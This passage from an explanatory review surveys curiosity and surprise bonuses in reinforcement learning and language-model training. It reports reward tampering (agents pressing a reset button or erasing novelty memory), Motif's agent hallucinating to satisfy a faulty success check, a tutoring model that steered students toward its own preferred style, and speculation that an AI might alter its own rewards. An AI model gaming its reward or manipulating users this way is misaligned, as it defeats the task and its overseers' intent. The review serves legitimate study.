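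Exploration and task learning can also be separated in time. *ActSafe* (As et al., 2024) first trains an agent only to reduce its uncertainty about its environment, then switches to the task reward and keeps the learned world model. On a task where the agent must swing up and balance a pole for rare rewards, this worked better than adding the uncertainty bonus to the task reward. An agent trained on the task reward alone learned nothing useful. The designer still has to decide how many episodes to spend exploring.

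### Exploring without breaking things

A robot can do damage while it explores, even if nobody ever deploys its exploration policy. Researchers handle this with a *safety constraint*. Each harmful event adds to a total, such as 1 for each collision, and the agent must keep the expected total below a limit.

A limit on damage is a separate requirement from a minimum level of task performance. Suppose a shelf of vases stands along the robot's path from the television to the exit. The robot can knock one over without slowing down, and the way the pieces scatter is always surprising.

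| Behavior | Task return | Vases broken | Does the task as well as possible | Breaks nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks straight out | 0.904 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Walks straight out and knocks over a vase | 0.904 | 1 | yes | no |
| Watches television forever | 0 | 0 | no | yes |
| Stays and throws vases | 0 | many | no | no |

EIPO's exact problem allows the first two behaviors but ranks the second higher, because its solution is the most surprising way of doing the task perfectly. A safety limit of zero broken vases allows the first and third, and a curious agent with only that limit would choose the television. It takes both constraints to make the agent walk straight out and leave the vases alone.

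Designers often subtract a fixed penalty for damage from the reward instead of setting a limit. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot-control models without a curiosity bonus, points out that a high enough reward can outweigh such a penalty. It instead uses a Lagrange multiplier that rises when the robot exceeds its cost limit, much as α rises in EIPO when the mixed policy falls behind on the task.

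ActSafe combines curiosity with a safety limit more directly. Like Plan2Explore, it rewards disagreement among several models of the world, but it tries a policy only if every model predicts that the policy will stay within the limit. Suppose the limit is 5 collisions and five models predict 0, 0, 1, 3 and 8. ActSafe rejects the policy because one model predicts 8, even though the average is 2.4. If exploring nearby brings all the predictions below 5, the policy becomes available, so curiosity helps the agent discover what else it can safely do.

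As and colleagues prove that an idealized version stays within the limit in every episode with high probability and eventually finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can reach safely. The proof requires at least one safe policy known at the start, a known cost function, and models with reliable error estimates. If a better policy lies beyond a region the agent can't safely cross, the guarantee doesn't cover it.

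In two simple control tasks, ActSafe incurred no safety costs during exploration. A curious agent without the constraint did, as did a version of ActSafe that used only the average prediction, but both had higher final task scores than ActSafe. On harder tasks with camera images, ActSafe greatly reduced violations but didn't eliminate them. For those tasks, the agent first practiced for 200,000 steps without penalties for unsafe behavior. A robot would have to do that practice in a simulator or under supervision.

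Some later work uses the word "intrinsic" for signals that promote caution. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (2025) adds an intrinsic reward based on the safety constraints. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) addresses agents that underestimate how much harm their actions will lead to. It uses a memory of past experience to add an intrinsic cost that steers them away from hazards. On a set of simulated movement tasks, its agents never violated the constraint during training. A surprise bonus can instead draw agents toward hazards, as it did when RND agents repeatedly interacted with dangerous skulls.

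## Do the guarantees hold while the agent is still learning?

The theorems about shaping and constraints concern the policy an agent should end up with, but don't predict which policy it will reach, or when. Forbes and colleagues, for example, guarantee that an agent can't exploit their converted bonus once it "has converged to an optimal policy". Most of the agents in the experiments so far trained for a fixed number of steps, whether or not they had converged.

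### How long a harmless bonus can mislead

In the two-door maze, the right door gives a reward of 1, and the closet on the left gives a bonus of 10 that the agent loses when it leaves. Suppose the agent already values the right door at 1 and moves each estimate a tenth of the way toward every new result. After two accidental trips to the closet, it values the left door at 1.8 and starts choosing it. That value drops below 1 only after 35 trips in all, or 88 if the bonus is 1,000.

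The theorem holds for bonuses of any size, so it puts no limit on this delay. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) call policy invariance "a fixed-point statement, not a convergence-rate statement" and warn that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily. They found that the best policy in a three-state example stayed the same even when some potentials were 20 times as large as the task reward. But they trained their agents without shaping, so they didn't measure the delay.

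Neural networks add complications that the theorems leave out. In theory, adding the same constant to every potential makes no difference, because it changes every policy's return equally, but Bahrpeyma cites a 2025 study by Müller and Kudenko in which it measurably improved learning. Bahrpeyma also reviews a theorem by Lidayan and colleagues that comes closer to covering training. It applies when the potential depends on the agent's whole history, has an upper limit and never falls. A bonus based on such a potential must eventually run out, as a bonus for discovering new rooms does in a finite building. So for any margin ε, there is a point in training after which the best policy for the combined reward loses at most ε on the task. But this is again a result about the best policy, which a particular learner may not have found by then.

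### A reward with a cap and a reset button

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer tested whether an agent learns a task when its combined reward makes doing the task optimal. The agent has three needs: to explore, to grasp and to open. Each is a number between 0 and 1 that starts every episode at 0.5 and grows a little on each step. A view the agent hasn't yet seen in the episode lowers the first need by 0.1. Picking something up removes the second need, and opening or closing a door removes the third. The total *drive* D is the sum of the three squared needs, and the agent's reward on each step is the amount by which D falls:

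r = D_before − D_after

Ignoring growth, the agent earns 0.5² − 0.4² = 0.09 for the first new view and 0.25 for the first pickup. It earns 0.75 for pressing the reset button at the start, because the button sets all three needs to zero.

This is a *homeostatic* reward, which the agent receives for relieving an internal need, much as eating relieves hunger. It isn't a surprise bonus, although one of the needs responds to novelty.

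The total reward has a cap because the drives cancel when added up. Without discounting, an episode earns the starting drive minus the final drive, which is at most 0.75. With discounting, an episode of T steps earns

0.75 − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γᵀ⁻²D_T₋₁) − γᵀ⁻¹D_T

No drive is ever negative, so the total still can't exceed 0.75. Letting the needs grow again doesn't help, because the agent loses reward as they grow and can only regain what it lost.

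The reward is close to potential-based shaping with Φ = −D. At γ = 0.99, the difference is a penalty of at most 0.03 per step for unmet needs, plus a penalty for any drive left at the end.

An episode that fails the task therefore earns at most 0.75 in total. Metoyer compared this limit with the return for solving two MiniGrid tasks, using 200 layouts of each. DoorKey is the key-and-door task from earlier sections, and KeyCorridor ends when the agent picks up a ball instead of reaching a goal. At the growth rates used with the button, an agent that presses it once or twice and takes the shortest route earns at least 1.46 in DoorKey and 1.56 in KeyCorridor. Taking the shortest route without pressing the button also earns more than 0.75 on every layout. Metoyer made these calculations after the experiments. They assume that the agent sees the whole layout, which the trained agents didn't.

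### Satisfied agents that didn't learn the task

Metoyer trained 20 agents in each setting with PPO for two million steps. Metoyer counted a run as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes near the end of training. *Advantage normalization* is a standard PPO option that rescales the estimates of how much better or worse each action turned out than expected.

| Task | Growth of needs per step | Advantage normalization | Task reward only | Needs, no button | Needs and button |
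|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | on | 11/20 | 20/20 | 1/20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | on | 11/20 | 11/20 | 1/20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | off | 0/20 | 20/20 | 0/20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | off | 0/20 | 20/20 | 0/20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | on | 20/20 | 20/20 | 0/20 |

Across the four DoorKey settings, agents solved the task in 71 of 80 runs without the button and in 2 of 80 with it. KeyCorridor is the clearest case of displacement, because every agent learned the task from the task reward alone and none learned it with the button.

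The final policies that PPO learned in DoorKey were nearly random. Their median entropy was between 1.84 and 1.94 in the four settings, and choosing evenly among the seven actions gives 1.946. An agent that chooses evenly presses the button on 14% of steps. The trained agents pressed it on 6–10% of steps when needs grew slowly and on 19–27% when needs grew faster. They picked up the key in most episodes but seldom opened the door, and their episodes usually lasted almost to the 640-step limit. When Metoyer replayed the final policies on the 200 layouts, they still collected 93–96% of the maximum reward for relieving needs.

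In DoorKey, 79 of the 80 agents with the button reached the goal at least once, and the median agent first did so after about 27,000 steps. Of those 79, 77 later failed, and only 7 of the 77 had begun to learn the task before getting worse. Most of these failures therefore differ from the one in Enduro, where an ICM bonus seems to have made an agent lose a skill it had learned.

### A possible explanation, and a price

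Metoyer proposed an explanation but didn't test it. A nearly random agent presses the button often enough to keep its needs low, so it already collects most of the 0.75. The remaining reward for relieving needs mainly teaches it when to press. Pressing also brings immediate, frequent rewards, while the goal reward is rare. When PPO normalizes each batch, the frequent rewards may set the scale and leave the occasional success with little influence.

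The runs don't show whether the last part of this explanation is correct. With normalization off, agents with the button still failed DoorKey, but so did agents trained on the task reward alone. Metoyer also kept PPO's other settings fixed, including the small reward for acting randomly, so different settings might have prevented the failure.

Charging for each press helped. These results are for DoorKey with slowly growing needs and normalization on:

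| Cost per press | Runs solved | Average success rate over all of training | Steps spent pressing at the end (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/20 | 4% | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3/20 | 15% | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20/20 | 60% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20/20 | 82% | 0.0% |
| No button | 20/20 | 90% | – |

In a simplified version of DoorKey, the best policy stops using the button once the penalty per press exceeds about 0.011. At a penalty of 0.01, the best policy still presses once and then solves the task, but most trained agents kept pressing and didn't solve it.

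The first part of Metoyer's explanation fits these results. With a penalty of 0.01, an agent that acts at random for a whole episode accumulates about 0.14 in discounted penalties, so acting randomly can still be worthwhile. With a penalty of 0.1, it accumulates about 1.43, more than it can earn by relieving needs. Metoyer did not test penalties between 0.01 and 0.1.

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each main round of experiments and grouped them into 23 hypotheses, of which 9 failed. One of the failed hypotheses was that agents would keep pressing at a cost of 0.1 and that only 3 of 20 would solve the task. Another was that agents would learn sooner if their needs grew back. The median agent took about 312,000 steps to learn when needs grew back and about 283,000 when they didn't.

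Some agents without a button repeatedly picked up and dropped the key, and predictions about this habit also failed. When needs grew by 1/30 per step, 18 of 20 DoorKey agents ended training with the habit. The habit was a bad strategy even for relieving needs. At a growth rate of 1/20, agents with it lost between 1.27 and 1.54 per episode because their other two needs went unmet. Metoyer expected the same habit in KeyCorridor, but no agent there kept it. A formula meant to predict the habit from the growth rate, discount factor and bonus weight also failed. So even someone who had designed the reward and calculated its best policy couldn't reliably predict how agents would fail.

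### A novelty bonus the agent can erase

Metoyer's experiments show that a trained agent can fail to learn the task even when the best policy does it. The risk is no smaller when the bonus rewards surprise. However, the failure rates are little evidence about surprise bonuses, because most of those have no cap and agents usually have no button that wipes their prediction networks. The need to explore was also a poor substitute for an ordinary novelty bonus. When it was the agent's only need, 11 of 20 agents learned DoorKey if the need grew very slowly, and none did if it grew faster. With a bonus based on how often the agent had seen a view during the episode, 17 of 20 learned it.

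The reset button is an example of *reward tampering*. It changes the numbers from which the learning system computes the reward, without doing anything that those numbers were meant to track. A noisy TV doesn't require tampering, because its surprises are real observations. For a surprise bonus, the closest equivalent to the reset button would be a novelty bonus whose memory the agent can erase, which Metoyer lists as untested.

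Such a bonus could be worse than the capped reward, because the agent could keep making the same view new again by erasing its memory. Suppose the agent is ten squares from the exit, where walking out is worth 0.904, and it can earn β by looking at a picture, erase its memory on the next move, and look again. With γ = 0.99, repeating this forever is worth β/(1 − γ²), or about 50β. If β is above about 0.018, this is worth more than walking out, so even the best policy abandons the task.

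The obvious protection is to keep the record where the agent can't change it. Tian, Weng and colleagues (2026) did this for agents that explore web applications in *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals*. An action counts as novel if it runs part of the application's code that no earlier action ran. They argue that a state must never count as new twice, because an agent could then collect rewards by cycling through a few states. They therefore keep the record of which code has run when the browser returns to the start page. They didn't test what an agent would do if it could erase the record.

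The E3B and NovelD bonuses that Malegaonkar and colleagues tested do clear their memory, but only between episodes. If an agent's return counts only the current episode, this clearing gives it no reason to end the episode early. A reset button that works during an episode would remove that protection.

### Searching for a reward that works

Designers could try to avoid such failures by choosing rewards that lead to good task performance in actual training runs. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), Metoyer searched for a reward based on four events: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing a door or opening a box. Twelve numbers define a reward, three for each event: its weight, how much it relieves a need, and how fast that need returns.

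Metoyer tried 120 rewards chosen by CMA-ES, an algorithm that concentrates its search near rewards that have already done well, and another 120 chosen at random. Each reward was used to train six agents, three on DoorKey and three on UnlockPickup, where the agent must unlock a door and pick up a box. Metoyer scored each reward by how often its agents succeeded during training, retested the best three from each method with new random seeds, and kept one from each method.

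The reward from CMA-ES also helped on a harder version of KeyCorridor that the search hadn't used. Averaged over training, agents with this reward succeeded in 46% of episodes, compared with 30% for the reward from random search, 6% for an episodic novelty bonus and 0.4% for the task reward alone. Metoyer's earlier hand-designed reward reached 77%, but in this task it responded specifically to the key and the locked door.

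Metoyer then trained new DoorKey agents with the CMA-ES reward and added a free reset button, which had not been available during the search. Average success over training fell from 83% to 14%, and the number of runs solved fell from 20 to 4 out of 20. In a separate set of runs, agents trained on the task reward alone had succeeded in 29% of episodes. The button raised the agents' intrinsic return per episode only slightly, from 0.592 to 0.637, out of a maximum of 0.640.

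This time, Metoyer had published the test and the rule for predicting its result before the search began. The rule predicted failure if pressing the button at the start of an episode would earn a positive reward. Metoyer points out that a search can only reject rewards for failures that occur in its test environments, and recommends including foreseeable exploits, such as a reset button, in those environments. Metoyer hasn't tested whether this produces a reward that resists those exploits, and it wouldn't cover exploits that nobody foresaw.

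### Adjusting the reward during training

Metoyer's search fixed the reward before the final agents began training. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, developed a method that keeps changing the reward as the agent learns. A neural network with parameters η assigns an intrinsic reward to each observation and action, and another with parameters θ determines the policy. The method alternates between two updates:

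1. It changes θ to increase the task return plus the weighted intrinsic return.
2. It changes η in the direction that would have made the first update produce a higher task return.

Suppose an agent turns left and then scores. A larger intrinsic reward for turning left would have made that action more likely after the first update, which would have raised the expected score. The second update therefore increases that reward. If turning left usually leads to a lower score, the method learns to discourage it.

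On 15 Atari games, agents with a learned reward did better on average than agents trained on the score alone. But Zheng and colleagues tried several settings for the method in each game and reported the best, which gave it an advantage. They also tested it on five simulated movement tasks, using the same settings throughout and delaying the task reward. The method helped on four of these tasks and hurt on the other, a four-legged robot called Ant.

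Zheng and colleagues allow the reward to change which policy is optimal. Real agents have limited data, memory and computing power, and many will never reach the optimal policy. A reward that changes the theoretical optimum may still lead such an agent to a better policy than it would otherwise have learned. Potential-based shaping instead preserves the optimum, without guaranteeing how well the agent actually performs.

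If pressing a reset button lowered the task return, this method's second update could reduce the reward for pressing it, which a frozen reward can't do. Zheng and colleagues didn't test this, and their reward has no stored needs or visit counts for an agent to erase. The second update also depends on task reward the agent has already received. If every episode earns zero, the update has no information about which actions help, so the method can't replace a surprise bonus on tasks where the agent hasn't found any reward.

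## How are surprise bonuses used in training language models?

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict existing text, and many then train it further with reinforcement learning. The task reward often comes from an automated check, such as comparing the model's final answer to a math problem with the known answer. Models trained this way tend to settle on a few approaches, so some researchers have added surprise bonuses to keep them trying others.

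### Learning from checked answers

In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe the state in text generation as the question plus everything the model has written so far, and the action as the next token. The reward is usually zero until the answer is complete.

PPO and *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO) dominate current training. With GRPO, the model answers each question several times, and the algorithm compares the rewards:

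advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets −1, and the model answers correctly in two of eight attempts. The right answers have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

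Reinforcement learning favors methods the model already uses. Suppose one correct method appears in 20% of the model's answers and another in 0.1%. A group of eight answers will include the common method 83% of the time and the rare one less than 1% of the time, so training keeps strengthening the common method and hardly ever rewards the rare one. *Guided-RLVR* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument in general form. The trained model gets more questions right on the first try, but over many tries it mostly repeats itself. Researchers call the accompanying loss of randomness *entropy collapse*.

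### What can surprise a model about its own text?

A bonus like the Intrinsic Curiosity Module's, which rewards errors in predicting the result of an action, can work in a video game, where an agent may not know what its next move will lead to. For a language model that is only writing, the bonus would soon fall to zero, because adding a token to a text always produces the same longer text.

Designers can instead base the bonus on how improbable the model's own tokens were. Each chosen token becomes part of the next state, so the token's surprisal is also the surprisal of that state. The model can then earn the bonus at any time by writing random text, which is improbable at every token. This is a form of the noisy TV problem. For answers of a fixed length, the average surprisal per token equals the entropy of the model's choices per token, so a model that maximized surprisal alone would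 learn to choose tokens at random and write gibberish.

Other things can still be uncertain, such as whether an unfinished solution will turn out right or how a user will reply.

### Two bonuses with a cap

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, tested one bonus based on the model's text and another based on its prospects of being right. CDE stands for Curiosity-Driven Exploration. The first bonus starts from the average surprisal of an answer's T tokens:

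B = −(1/T) × Σ log π(token | question and earlier tokens)

This is the logarithm of the answer's *perplexity*. Because it is an average, the model can't raise it just by writing more. The total reward is

r + ω × min(|r|/κ, αB)

where r is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Dai and colleagues set κ to 3 and α to 1, so with ω = 1 the bonus can't exceed a third. The table shows the totals for answers whose tokens typically had a probability of 95% or 75%.

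| Answer | Bonus | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right, familiar (95%) | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| Right, surprising (75%) | 0.29 | 1.29 |
| Wrong, familiar (95%) | 0.05 | −0.95 |
| Wrong, surprising (75%) | 0.29 | −0.71 |

Every right answer earns a higher combined reward than every wrong one. The model also receives the bonus only once per answer, so the bonus can't accumulate as it does for an agent watching a television. The policy with the highest combined reward therefore still answers correctly wherever it can. The bonus favors surprising answers among the right ones, much as EIPO's exact problem uses surprise as a tiebreaker, so it isn't strictly policy-invariant.

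But GRPO can undo the cap because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a group has four wrong answers with bonuses of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25. Without the bonus, the model would learn nothing from them. With it, their advantages run from −1.34 to 1.34, so the most surprising wrong answer is reinforced nearly as strongly as a right answer was in the earlier example. On questions the model can't yet solve, surprise alone determines what it learns. That could help it drop a failing method, but the replacement may be no better. Dai and colleagues prove that their bonus penalizes confident mistakes more than hesitant ones, but their proof uses the reward before this normalization.

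The second bonus is for PPO, which trains a *critic* to estimate the reward an unfinished answer will get. Dai and colleagues gave the critic several outputs, or *heads*, and set B to the standard deviation of the heads' estimates. They added this bonus to each token's advantage, again capped at a third of the advantage's size. Perplexity measures only unusual wording, whereas this bonus measures disagreement among estimates of whether the answer will be right. That disagreement shrank during training, so the bonus faded without a schedule.

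Dai and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, disagreement among the critic's heads approximates a count bonus. The proof relies on each head training on a different random part of the data. If every head sees all the data, the formula gives a bonus of zero. But in the experiments, a critic with four heads that each saw all the data did as well as one whose heads each saw half, so the theorem can't fully explain the gains.

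### What the bonuses gained

Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on math problems and averaged its accuracy over four sets of test questions.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.2% |
| With perplexity bonus, constant ω | 48.2% |
| With perplexity bonus, ω falling linearly | 48.7% |
| With perplexity bonus, ω falling along a cosine curve | 49.7% |
| With perplexity bonus, removed abruptly | 50.6% |
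| PPO | 46.5% |
| With perplexity bonus | 47.7% |
| With 2 critic heads | 46.6% |
| With 4 critic heads | 48.5% |
| With 16 critic heads | 48.6% |

The largest gains came when the model had 16 tries at each question. On the 2024 AIME, an American math contest with 30 questions, the model trained with GRPO alone solved 41.9% of the questions at least once. Adding the perplexity bonus raised this to 48.5%, or about two more questions. Dai and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

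The perplexity bonus helped only when its weight, ω, was reduced during training. With a constant ω, the average gain disappeared, and accuracy on the MATH benchmark fell from 87.3% to 85.1%. Dai and colleagues think removing the bonus abruptly worked best because the gentler schedules weakened exploration too early. GRPO's normalization may also help explain this result. When all the answers in a group are wrong, a smaller ω shrinks the differences between their rewards, but dividing by the standard deviation enlarges them again. The bonus therefore keeps nearly its full effect on such groups until ω reaches zero.

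Both bonuses slowed learning at first, but the models later overtook the baselines. With the perplexity bonus, the model also stayed more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, which kept its confidence useful as a signal. During ordinary GRPO training, the model became equally confident in both.

### Which exploration is useful?

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Experience is the Best Teacher*, object that methods such as CDE don't consider which exploration will help the model learn. In their test on 500 medical questions, branching wherever the model was most uncertain about the next token produced fewer passing answers than ordinary random sampling with the same number of attempts. This suggests that uncertainty can be a poor guide to finding better answers, but the test involved no training, so it doesn't show that a bonus like CDE's does harm.

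Their own method, HeRL, scores answers against a checklist. It takes the best answer that still fails some items, tells the model which ones it missed, and asks for a revision. The original answer then earns a bonus of

0.05 × (revised score − original score)

If a revision raises the score from 0.6 to 0.9, the original answer earns an extra 0.015. This bonus rewards an answer for being a good starting point for a better one, and an answer earns nothing for being strange.

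Guided-RLVR changes how the model samples its answers. When the model finishes a sentence and its next word is uncertain, a small controller raises the probability of a word such as "However" or "Wait" to 50%. Only correct math answers that used one of these promoted words receive a bonus, which depends on how much the model's reasoning increased the probability it assigns to the answer. If that probability rises from 10% to 80%, the gain for a one-token answer is ln 8 ≈ 2.1, before scaling and clipping. Because this bonus rewards the model for reducing its uncertainty, the exploration has to come from the controller.

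Guided-RLVR had the best average score with both models and both training algorithms tested, beating the strongest alternative by 1.1 to 2.8 points. Its controller had extra training that the alternatives lacked. Two other exploration methods, one rewarding entropy and the other rewarding diversity in the model's internal representations, produced less varied solutions than plain GRPO.

### When the model's own signals are the whole reward

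Some rewards are computed from the model's own confidence, entropy or diversity, without a correct answer to compare with. Summarizing earlier research, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) write in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* that such rewards tend to lead to reward hacking or a collapse in diversity.

Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, reward a model for answers that would change its parameters only slightly if it trained on them. This favors familiar text, the opposite of what a surprise bonus does. The size of the change averaged about 180 for answers of 250 tokens and 90 for answers of 1,000, because the effects of individual tokens partly cancel out. A model could therefore double its apparent quality by writing four times as much. Without a correction for length, answers became much longer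 and accuracy collapsed. With the correction, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8% on math, compared with 67.1% for one trained on correct answers.

A self-computed reward can work, but designers have to find and close its loopholes. CDE is less vulnerable to them because it adds its bonus to a correctness reward. It is still vulnerable when every answer in a group is wrong, because the model's own signal is then the whole reward.

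### Curiosity about the user

A bonus can reward a model for learning about the person it is talking to. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to teach simulated students who preferred either stories or hands-on activities. After each turn, another model estimated the probability p of the student's true preference. The main versions of the bonus rewarded an increase in p or in its logarithm. Another version rewarded the model at every turn with p minus the 50% expected from guessing.

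If p rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the first turn and stays there, the first kind of bonus totals 0.4. The every-turn version adds another 0.4 on each later turn, and the model trained with it learned to prolong conversations.

Wan and colleagues justify rewarding increases in p with the theorem on potential-based shaping. But the theorem requires the potential to be zero when a conversation ends, and their formulas don't include that correction. This leaves a bonus equal to the total increase in p, multiplied by a weight of 9. The teacher can therefore gain from identifying the student's preference even if doing so doesn't increase the task reward.

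Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, compared each teacher's conversations with those of a teacher trained without the bonus. These are the percentages of comparisons that the curious teacher won:

| Bonus | Adapts to the student | Overall conversation quality |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in p | 75% | 40% |
| Increase in log p | 74% | 58% |
| p at every turn | 63% | 41% |
| Information gain | 74% | 33% |
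| Certainty about the student, right or wrong | 48% | 65% |

The model's curiosity didn't replace its helpfulness when the bonus was for log p. Three of the other bonuses improved personalization but somewhat reduced quality. Wan and colleagues picked the training checkpoint with the best conversation quality from those with the highest bonuses, so the quality scores may be inflated.

The teacher trained with the certainty bonus had the highest quality score, but it also had the worst side effect. It pushed students toward hands-on activities, which made the students easier to classify. It won 96% of the personalization comparisons for students who liked such activities and 0.5% for those who preferred stories. In one conversation, a student asked for stories, and the teacher replied that it preferred hands-on learning "too". The quality judge wasn't given the students' preferences, so its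 score couldn't reflect this failure. Real users might have objected more than the simulated students did.

### Hallucinating the goal

A language model can also supply the intrinsic reward for another agent. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) asked Meta's Llama 2 which of two messages from the dungeon game NetHack was more promising. They turned its preferences into a reward for a game-playing agent and divided the reward for each message by the cube of the number of times it had appeared in the episode, so a message earned an eighth as much the second time. The reward combined novelty with the language model's judgment, so it wasn't a pure surprise bonus.

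In one task, the agent had to find the oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. With both rewards, it succeeded in about 30% of episodes, while agents with only the task reward never succeeded. But the successful agent almost never left the first level. It waited for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate the corpse, which made the agent hallucinate, so other monsters looked like random characters. The agent stood peacefully beside one until it looked like the oracle, and the game counted the task as complete.

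The mistake was in the task reward. The success check was based on which character appeared next to the agent on the screen, and hallucination changed that character. As with the reset button in the tampering experiments, the agent had altered the information used to compute its reward. The intrinsic reward helped it survive long enough to discover the trick, but the trick would have yielded just as much task reward even if the bonus had been perfectly policy-invariant.

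Klissarov and colleagues then required the agent to be sober when it met the oracle, and it still succeeded, though less often. When they reworded the instructions to Llama 2 but kept the faulty check, the agent also went down to look for the real oracle. A small change in the intrinsic reward can thus determine whether an agent finds a loophole, but removing the loophole requires repairing the check.

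*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a contrasting case from Pokémon Red, in which the bonus caused the problem. An agent rewarded for new screens stayed in the starting town because the moving water and flowers kept producing them. Raising the threshold for what counted as new fixed this.

CDE's cap also depends on an accurate check. If the checker accepts a wrong answer, the model gets the full reward for a right one, and an unusual way of passing the check earns a larger bonus than a familiar one.

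### What leading laboratories use

As of late 2026, none of these papers reports that a leading laboratory used a surprise bonus to train a released model. PPO and GRPO, the standard methods according to Yang and colleagues' survey, can run with or without one. Researchers at Tencent, Google DeepMind and Meta worked on CDE, the dialogue bonus and Motif, but tested them on a small open model, simulated lessons and a game. Laboratories don't publish everything about their training, so the lack of a public example is only weak evidence that they don't use such bonuses.

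## Would an advanced AI keep curiosity as a goal of its own?

A surprise bonus is normally used only in training, but the model may keep looking for surprises afterward if training made finding them one of its goals. An AI that is curious as a *means* seeks information only when knowing more helps it do something else, while one that is curious as an *end* seeks it whether or not it is useful. Curiosity as an end can compete with the task, as it did in the library.

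### What a piece of information is worth

Decision theorists put a number on curiosity as a means. The *value of information* is how much better an agent expects to do if it looks before it chooses. Suppose an agent has one chance to pick between two doors and gets a reward of 1 if it picks the way out. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the way out is on the left. Before choosing, it can get one of these:

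| Information | Chance of getting out | Value of information | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | – | – |
| A map that is always right | 100% | 0.2 | 0.72 |
| A hint that is right 90% of the time | 90% | 0.1 | 0.36 |
| A hint that is right 70% of the time | 80% | 0 | 0.08 |
| A book that reveals whether the architect was left-handed (even odds) | 80% | 0 | 1 |

The better hint is valuable because it can change the agent's choice. If it points right, the probability that the way out is on the left falls from 80% to 31%, and the agent switches doors. If the worse hint points right, that probability falls only to 63%, so the agent goes left whichever way the hint points. The worse hint therefore has no value to the agent, even though it carries some information.

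If each item costs 0.05, an agent that only wants to get out should buy the map, while one that wants information for its own sake should buy the book, which is useless for getting out.

### Why designers might build in a drive

The agent can calculate these values only because it already knows about the doors, the odds and the reliability of the hints, none of which it knows at the start of training. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (revised 2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes calls this a bootstrapping problem. Byrnes focuses on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, and in particular on AGI that learns from scratch, as much of the brain does. He assumes that such an AGI will need a curiosity drive in its reward function to work.

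Byrnes thinks designers could probably turn the curiosity drive off later. An AI trying to invent a better solar cell would have learned that looking for surprises helps with inventing things, so it would look for them for the sake of the solar cell. People do the same when they read a very boring book because it will help them with something they want.

Byrnes expects designers to write a curiosity drive into the reward function because it makes their systems more capable. He thinks it also makes them less safe, since an AI may satisfy its curiosity at the expense of things people value. In his example, an AI hesitates to save someone from a burning house because it is curious how people behave when they're on fire. One critic objected that an AI without curiosity might fail to notice something useful, such as a fire hose. Byrnes answered that a chess program needs no special drive to protect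 its queen, because it can learn from experience that losing the queen is usually bad.

A curiosity drive may not lead an AI to learn about the world. Byrnes worries that the AI could spend forever running Rule 110 in its head. Rule 110 is a simple rule for turning one row of black and white cells into the next, and it produces endlessly complicated patterns, so the AI could satisfy its curiosity without observing anything outside itself. Byrnes therefore suspects that AGI will also need an innate drive to pay attention to things like people, language and technology, at least early in training.

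Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe the wider problem that reward functions often mix what people ultimately want with their beliefs about how to get it. A curiosity drive is an example, because the designer wants a solar cell, believes that exploration will help, and rewards the AI for both.

### Would turning off the drive remove what it taught?

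Turning off a reward doesn't directly change what an agent has already learned. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes explains that many reinforcement learning agents judge their plans with a learned value function rather than the reward function. The two can differ in situations the agent hasn't experienced. His example is a person who avoids an addictive drug because of their learned values, even though their brain's reward function would score it highly.

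Suppose opening a book earned an average curiosity bonus of 1 during training, and the designers then cut the bonus to zero. A learner that moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward each new result will still value a book at 0.35 after opening ten more, and the value will fall below 0.1 only after 22. If the designers stop training when they remove the bonus, the estimate stays at 1. It would therefore be safer to remove the bonus early and keep training on the task for a long time afterwards.

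A capable AI might also try to prevent the change. Byrnes points out that people sometimes alter their own rewards to match their values, as when someone with alcoholism takes disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant. An AI that valued discovery could likewise alter its own rewards to restore its bonus.

There is little evidence about how much curiosity would remain. The PIES agents' scores in Montezuma's Revenge fell as their bonus faded, but the scores don't show whether the agents had stopped looking for new things or had only become worse at finding points.

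### Doing without the drive

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that an advanced AI would need curiosity as an end in itself. They argue this in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares had argued earlier that people confuse the claim that an AI must do the things curiosity makes humans do with the claim that it must care about those things for their own sake.

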